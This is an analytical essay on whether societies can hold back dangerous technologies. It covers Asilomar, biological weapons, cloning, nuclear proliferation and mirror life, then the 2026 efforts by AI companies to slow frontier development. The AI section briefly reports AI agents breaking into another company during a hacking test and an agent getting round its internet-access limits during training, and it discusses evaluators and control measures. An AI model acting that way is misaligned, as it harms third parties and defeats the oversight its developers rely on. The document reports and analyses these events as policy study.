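The voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned these precautions into rules in 1976. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene broke the rules by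 using a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had approved it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the breach became public only months later.

Experiments then suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval. Human insulin made by bacteria reached American patients in the same period, so the pause can't have harmed them much. Asilomar is good evidence that a small scientific community can stop for a few months while it works out precautions. But the scientists expected to resume, and they never had to decide what to do about a real and lasting danger.

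### Biological weapons

While Western biologists were debating these precautions, some Soviet scientists were persuading their government that the same techniques could produce better weapons.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. American trials in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons might work, and could infect people over very large areas. But Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anybody used germs against America, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

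The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, partly in the mistaken belief that the Americans were cheating too. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only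 after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

AI Impacts gives Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing what people widely condemn. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for the treaty's first seventeen years. More trust would not have prevented this, because the United States really was holding back and Soviet leaders didn't believe it. Negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

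The convention had some value. The United States has, as far as anyone knows, kept to its decision for more than fifty years, and no government has openly used biological weapons since 1945. But the United States saw little use for the weapons it gave up, and another country that did see a use for them, and had little fear of inspection, kept them.

### Human cloning and edited children

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States never passed a federal ban. A religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned child but offered no proof, and almost thirty years after Dolly there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby.

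Revulsion and difficulty each explain part of this. Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method only in 2018, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogates to get two healthy babies. Any doctor who tried this with people would have had to expect many miscarriages and perhaps sick children, and the only obvious customers would have been people who wanted genetic copies of themselves. Barnett and colleagues say that human cloning became feasible about a generation ago, but it isn't clear that anyone could do it reliably even now.

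Editing the genes of an embryo is much easier. In 2015, organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors could already prevent infection safely by washing the father's sperm. A third edited child was born later.

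Nobody had stopped He in time, and the world found out largely because he had registered the trial and wanted recognition for it. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, and the US Congress has repeatedly barred regulators from considering trials using edited embryos. There have been no further confirmed births from edited embryos. In 2025, however, American start-ups announced plans to study embryo editing, while several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

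He Jiankui's experiment may have harmed the three children, but it did not make the technology spread. When a breach does limited damage, governments can tighten the rule afterwards, but this would not work for something that copies itself.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that in the 1970s an American president might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa also built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and three former Soviet republics gave up weapons they had inherited.

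The comparison makes the policy look somewhat more successful than it was, because Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger. But many countries did seriously consider building the bomb. Maas counts between 31 and 38 weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered. If each belonged to a different country, about 70 per cent of those countries never built a weapon. The share would be lower if we excluded governments that only considered a programme.

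In 1954 the head of Sweden's armed forces called for nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion, and Swedish scientists worked on a design. The government kept postponing a decision while opposition grew and the cost became clearer. In 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of building their own weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under strong American pressure.

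Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries are keeping their promises, but they have missed secret work. Iraq ran a large nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while it was under inspection, and the world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors then gained wider powers in many countries. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Some governments have also used force, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

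The Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, but it applies unequally. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament and still have about 12,000 warheads. The treaty also came after the bomb was invented. Slowing the spread of a known technology is in one way easier than preventing its invention, because governments already understood the danger and knew that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The earlier Baruch Plan tried to stop the race near its beginning, but it failed.

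### Mirror life

Mirror life is a rare attempt to give up a technology years before anyone can make it. In the other cases, people had already built the technology or were close to doing so.

Many molecules have two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses mainly left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check might not recognise it, and neither might the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Most antibiotics would have little effect. It could use fewer nutrients, but if it could still grow in the wild, it might cause fatal infections in many species.

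In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms, CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports. Several of them had earlier regarded this as a long-term goal but changed their minds after studying the danger, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore in The Straits Times. They thought the capability was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts it at ten to thirty years. The danger is an extrapolation from known biology, and nobody can fully confirm it without making the organism.

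Making a mirror cell seems to offer little benefit beyond the scientific achievement. Partial progress offers more, because mirror molecules resist being broken down in the body, which can make them useful as medicines. More than twenty approved drugs contain at least one mirror-image building block. Some of the methods used to make these molecules would also help to build a mirror cell. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, therefore finds that prevention is not easy despite near agreement about the danger.

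Official bodies have responded quickly to the risks of mirror organisms. In March 2026 a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a moratorium. The most concrete step is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A footnote to its list of dangerous research bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy is dated 20 July, and the administration published it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

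The policy has large gaps. It reaches privately funded work only indirectly, by requiring institutions that take federal money for biology to report such research. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous work by American organisations would require further legislation. The policy generally allows research done only on computers. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and there is still no binding global ban.

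Biologists also disagree about which research to restrict. The Singapore commentary proposes closer scrutiny as research approaches a self-copying mirror organism, with boundaries that change as the science develops. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, was more sceptical of adjusting the rules along the way in a strategy it published in July 2026. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND expects few reliable warning signs and thinks containment could become impossible with the first successful experiment. It recommends working openly with China and other scientific powers, because an effort limited to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

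RAND is probably right about the last step, since a rule that took effect only after evidence of harm would be useless. But earlier stages leave traces, such as papers, grants and orders for unusual molecules. Scientists could combine the two approaches by agreeing now on a point that no laboratory may pass and monitoring work more closely as it nears that point. RAND's researchers are assessing how close science has come and who might want to go further, according to its project page, *Mirror Life*. Some laboratories have already said that they would like to build a mirror cell, and researchers in Minnesota reported in 2026 that they had assembled an ordinary synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations.

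### Did anyone give up a decisive advantage?

Barnett and colleagues would discount most of this history, because their test counts only technologies that have a quick, overwhelming advantage and no substitute. The table applies this test to the five cases.

| Technology | Quick, decisive advantage? | Available substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Risky recombinant DNA experiments | For some careers, but not for a country | Safer experiments |
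| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear weapons, for countries that had them |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | No | Ordinary reproduction, embryo screening |
| Nuclear weapons | Plausibly, for a country that fears invasion | An ally's protection, for some |
| Mirror life | None that anyone has identified | Making mirror molecules chemically |

Only nuclear weapons come close to passing this test. Several countries built them, but most that considered it did not. An ally's protection explains many of these decisions, but Sweden was neutral and had no formal promise of help, though it may have expected American support anyway. South Africa gave up finished weapons, but by then the threats around it had receded.

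Drago's objection that determinists assess a technology's advantage only in hindsight does not apply to some of the judgements in the table. Before Nixon renounced biological weapons, his advisers had decided that they added little, and the biologists had found few benefits in mirror life when they called for restraint. In 1997 it was obvious that a cloned child would take some twenty years to grow up, so the claim that cloning brings no quick advantage is not just hindsight.

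Sweden is harder for determinists to explain. Its military leaders judged nuclear weapons very valuable in the 1950s, but the government later decided they were not worth having. Anyone who now says the advantage was never decisive is relying on the fact that nobody invaded. Ukraine, by contrast, gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, when many people thought them more trouble than they were worth, and Russia's invasions have since made some Ukrainians regret it. But Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so we can't be sure they would have protected it.

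There is no clear case in which every rival gave up a technology that all of them had judged decisive and irreplaceable, which limits what optimists can claim. But very few technologies have met that standard, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that restraint fails. The standard also leaves out danger to the owner. A weapon that would probably kill its makers gives them no decisive advantage, however powerful it is, and they may give it up for that reason if they believe the warning in time.

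### The cases nobody hears about

Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because new weapons and broken treaties are memorable, while cancelled projects get little mention. Suppose governments considered 100 weapons, built 70 and gave up 30. If historians wrote about 60 of the 70 but only 3 of the 30, readers would think that governments gave up about 5 per cent of the weapons they considered, rather than 30 per cent.

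Other biases work in the opposite direction. Someone collecting examples of restraint will find projects that engineers dropped because the technology would never have worked. Maas accepts that the reasons for abandoning a technology are often hard to separate, but he thinks observers are too quick to assume that it was never viable.

Violations can also stay secret. A survey of restraint in 1978 would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union was then breaking it on a vast scale. Archives may later reveal violations behind some of today's apparent successes. Both biases are probably large, and nobody has measured either, so we can't tell from the surveys whether restraint is more common than people think.

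### What kind of restraint lasts

Delay has the best support from past cases. A few scientists stopped the riskiest gene-splicing experiments for months without any inspectors, and several governments put off nuclear weapons for years until they no longer wanted them. Delay does not require anyone to prove that a technology must never exist, and it can end when people have better precautions. It is easiest when few groups can do the work and each expects the others to stop too.

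Limits on a technology's use and spread can last for decades even if some people break them. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and the number of nuclear powers has grown far more slowly than Kennedy feared. Such limits work better when inspectors can look for something physical, such as enriched uranium. Limits can also slow the technology itself. AI Impacts found that nuclear power plants at first became cheaper as countries built more of them. It also found that from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

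The evidence that any technology has been given up for good is much weaker, mainly because the best cases are recent. No human clone has been confirmed in thirty years, but there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of that even if the chance of a first clone were almost 10 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of another fifty years without one would be below 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but thirty years is too short a record to show that.

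Even a low failure rate could be too high for a ban on mirror life. If twenty laboratories could make a mirror bacterium, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year, the chance that none would do so within fifty years would be about 37 per cent. If the scientists' fears are correct, a ban that only made such work rare would delay a catastrophe without preventing it, unless people used the delay to find a defence.

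## The AI race and the attempts to slow it

Companies in the United States and China have been racing for years to build more powerful AI. In 2026 several people leading that race said publicly that it was going too fast, and some of them slowed down. What happened next is evidence about whether anyone can control a race already under way.

### Founded for fear of each other

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was one of the first companies to openly try to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. (The email came out later in a lawsuit.) Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. Some of its senior researchers left around the end of 2020, by most accounts partly over safety,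 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with Dario Amodei as chief executive.

This resembles the start of the Manhattan Project, when fear of a German bomb led Szilard to press for an American one. Google was a more serious competitor than Germany had been, since it owned a strong laboratory. But Altman's email also assumed that nobody could stop the technology, and people who act on that assumption make it harder to stop.

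In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why someone worried about AI would start a company to build it. He thought how dangerous AI would be depended on how people built it, and that a careful company could raise standards everywhere by competing for staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

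OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman now calls it a "bumbling preview". Anthropic had trained an early version of its model, Claude, some months earlier and decided not to release it, and Google had mostly kept its own chatbot internal. ChatGPT's release led both companies to end this restraint and bring out rival products within a few months.

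Concern about safety probably sped up the race at first. OpenAI might not have existed without the fear of Google, and Anthropic later added another strong competitor. It is harder to say how much difference this made, because Google researchers had published the basic design of these systems in 2017 and computing power was getting cheaper, so somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot within a few years anyway. Founding these companies also put people who worry about AI in charge of two of its leading developers, which did most of the slowing in 2026.

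The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. The safety gains don't justify that race if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as thezvi thinks they are. Amodei strengthens this objection in a footnote, where he says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic could therefore have stayed a little behind and kept some of the benefit.

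### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it the same month he set up a new AI company, xAI. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause in response.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says slowing AI development made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. He compares studying those models to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

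This fits Bostrom's view that safety research becomes most productive once researchers have something close to the dangerous system. But the state of the models was not the only thing that mattered, because governments needed time too. They could have used a delay in 2023 to train inspectors or write laws, though a six-month pause might not have been long enough. In the autumn of 2026, American companies were still asking Congress for basic rules.

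### A dropped promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise applied regardless of what rivals did, so it would have hurt Anthropic's competitive position most in a close race, which is also when the race models predict that companies will take the greatest risks.

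Anthropic still held back particular models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had kept a model called Mythos from general release between February and June, and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. The company had judged the model too good at finding weaknesses in software.

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, largely because AI now wrote most of it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company asked developers to build a way to slow or stop together before they needed it. In July an open letter titled *Pacing the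 Frontier* appeared, and Amodei later used the phrase for his own plan.

OpenAI had more immediate reasons to slow down. In July a swarm of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and in September another agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in August that the company was slowing development and releases. It stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. After the September incident it stopped training and testing its most capable models altogether while it worked on safeguards.

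### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had been accelerating its own development since about the summer and because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could hijack computers across the whole internet.

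Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of international agreement in the plan. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei compared this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

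The superpowers' missile limits are a useful but imperfect comparison. They capped missiles that satellites could count, and each side kept enough to feel safe. A limit on the speed of AI development would leave the gap between two countries roughly as it was, so the country behind may want better terms. Inspectors would also have to examine data centres and the work of research teams to check compliance.

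Altman said he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

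The quick agreement on evaluators is the best evidence for the Race to the Top, since one company made a burdensome promise and its main rival matched it within days. But using evaluators doesn't necessarily slow a company down. thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. The limited access matters for the rest of the plan because Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace.

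### Antitrust law and investors

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly could be one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because it was up to Congress to decide whether competition in an industry was dangerous.

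Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company may slow down alone and can generally copy a rival's safety practice if it decides to do so independently. The legal risk is greatest when rivals agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. Yet the models of rivalry imply that companies should adopt a common limit. Congress could remove the obstacle by exempting such agreements from antitrust law or by imposing the limit itself.

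Investors have so far been less of an obstacle to slowing down than one might expect. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later Amodei announced a delay to the next model, and the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher. This is weak evidence that investors approve of caution because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day and the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. But investors showed no sign of opposing the delay. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its public purpose against profit.

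A delay that drove away the company's customers would be a harder test. OpenAI avoided some of this pressure by postponing its own public offering while it continued its safety work.

### Washington and Beijing

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Congress was also reluctant to act. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that lawmakers should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Johnson attended and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

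The accord is voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that officials and companies set on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and a committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies also promised minimum standards for internal controls meant to catch models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. These measures may make the race safer, but none of the milestones limits its speed.

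The government has not acted, despite its power over AI companies. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts. If officials can restrict a company's models in one afternoon on national security grounds, they could probably find a way to delay a model too.

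Their main argument against doing so is that China could catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says Trump has cited this danger as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei replies that the United States can instead protect its lead by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China and stopping Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. The lead would then give American companies room to be careful.

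American chip policy has not been consistent with a fear of losing the race. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, although none had shipped by then. A government that valued every month of its lead would probably not have approved these sales. But in November 2026 the administration restricted the renting of computing power, and House leaders from both parties supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill.

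Tighter chip controls could make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. If the United States asks for restraint while cutting off China's chips, Chinese officials may well think it wants to win the race. In an assurance game, such suspicion can be enough to keep both sides racing.

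The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. The United States and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but they took another nine years to agree to limit their missiles. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war, but it gives neither country a reason to train its next model more slowly.

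### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The company wanted better alignment, so that the model behaves as people intend, and better protection for its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints his statement that no incident had prompted the delay.

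Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is one of five principles he proposes for legislation, along with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities.

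On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safeguards and human abilities improve. They argue that even a system whose goals match people's might be impossible to control if nobody could understand it. In a passage quoted in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of humanity's future, and ask other developers to promise the same.

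Altman and Brockman's limits would need a measure of capability, and they suggest starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Developers can calculate it with little computing power, but it could miss important changes. A model that practises hacking after pretraining may become much more dangerous without predicting ordinary text any better. Altman and Brockman would therefore use perplexity alongside other tests and base the first threshold on whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing.

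### How much is six weeks?

Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks become about 27 per cent longer in six weeks and eight times as long in a year. Amodei's hoped-for extra year would take nearly nine six-week delays.

He is also right to call six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, and between about a ninth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which he thinks American companies lead Chinese ones. The same delay can therefore use up much of a company's lead and still be short compared with the time that safety research may need.

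The effect of the waiting period depends on how often new models arrive. If one arrived every four months and all further progress depended on using it, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 10 per cent and a 90-day wait by about 42 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could go on working with older models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even a 42 per cent slowdown, from the strictest wait that Amodei proposes, would not quite bring the company back to last year's pace.

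How much a delay improves safety depends mainly on what people do with the time. In Bostrom's illustrative figures, a six-week delay during the most productive period would remove about 13 per cent of the risk, but at the slower rate of 10 per cent a year it would remove about 1 per cent. Anthropic seems to be using the time. According to InfoCom, dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are due to join them. A delay without such work would reduce risk much less and could create an overhang.

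### Who slowed and who followed

The main delays of 2026 were these.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training | Two weeks or more |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
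| From November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models in capability research | 14 days each |

Two companies near the front of the race slowed down although no law required them to. This is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. Both had large revenues and a lead over most of their rivals, and restraint should be possible in theory under those conditions.

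There is little sign that others slowed down too. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Release dates are an imperfect measure of pace, since Google may have finished training those models earlier and taken precautions that it did not announce. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals have comparable standards, and that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It now wants common thresholds so that careful companies do not fall behind.

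The delays were also partial. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November, but has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. A single company can control what it does next, but it has much less control over the race as a whole.

### Doubts about the slowdown

Some critics think these appeals serve the companies that make them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a joint slowdown in June, days after confidentially filing to go public. Scientific American reports that sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy, and that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is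 Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggests that Altman is himself in a position to do something about it.

Tech Trenches makes the more useful objection that outsiders cannot check the delay, because Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. The post accepts that the company did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that the six weeks were only one of several costly steps, including the transfer of researchers to safety work. Both points are fair reasons to give evaluators real access. Whether the restraint continues when it stops being good for business matters more than mixed motives, and the promise that Anthropic dropped in February is a reason for doubt.

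Others think a legal speed limit would do harm. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. The first worry is serious for a regulator with broad powers, but a fixed waiting period gives officials less discretion than a general power to block models. The second depends on the rule: a wait only for models that advance the frontier would fall mainly on the leading companies, whereas expensive audits for everyone would favour them. Amodei says that obeying the rules should not shield companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to pass stricter ones.

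An unnamed speaker quoted by Scientific American thought a pause was impossible because, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Three months later Musk endorsed Amodei's argument, which shows that public positions can change quickly, but he did not commit to any particular delay.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first reason applies only if China would keep building AI during a pause, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he opposes a worldwide pause or only doubts that one is possible. According to thezvi, Amodei also doesn't explain why he is confident that AI can be safe, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

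Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to go much further. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The ban would face the usual difficulty of permanent bans, but even if the bill fails, it could make a waiting period look moderate.

The November elections have made some legislation more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. That would inform the public about the pace but not limit it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome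 a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A law to slow the race would therefore need Republican support, and probably Trump's signature.
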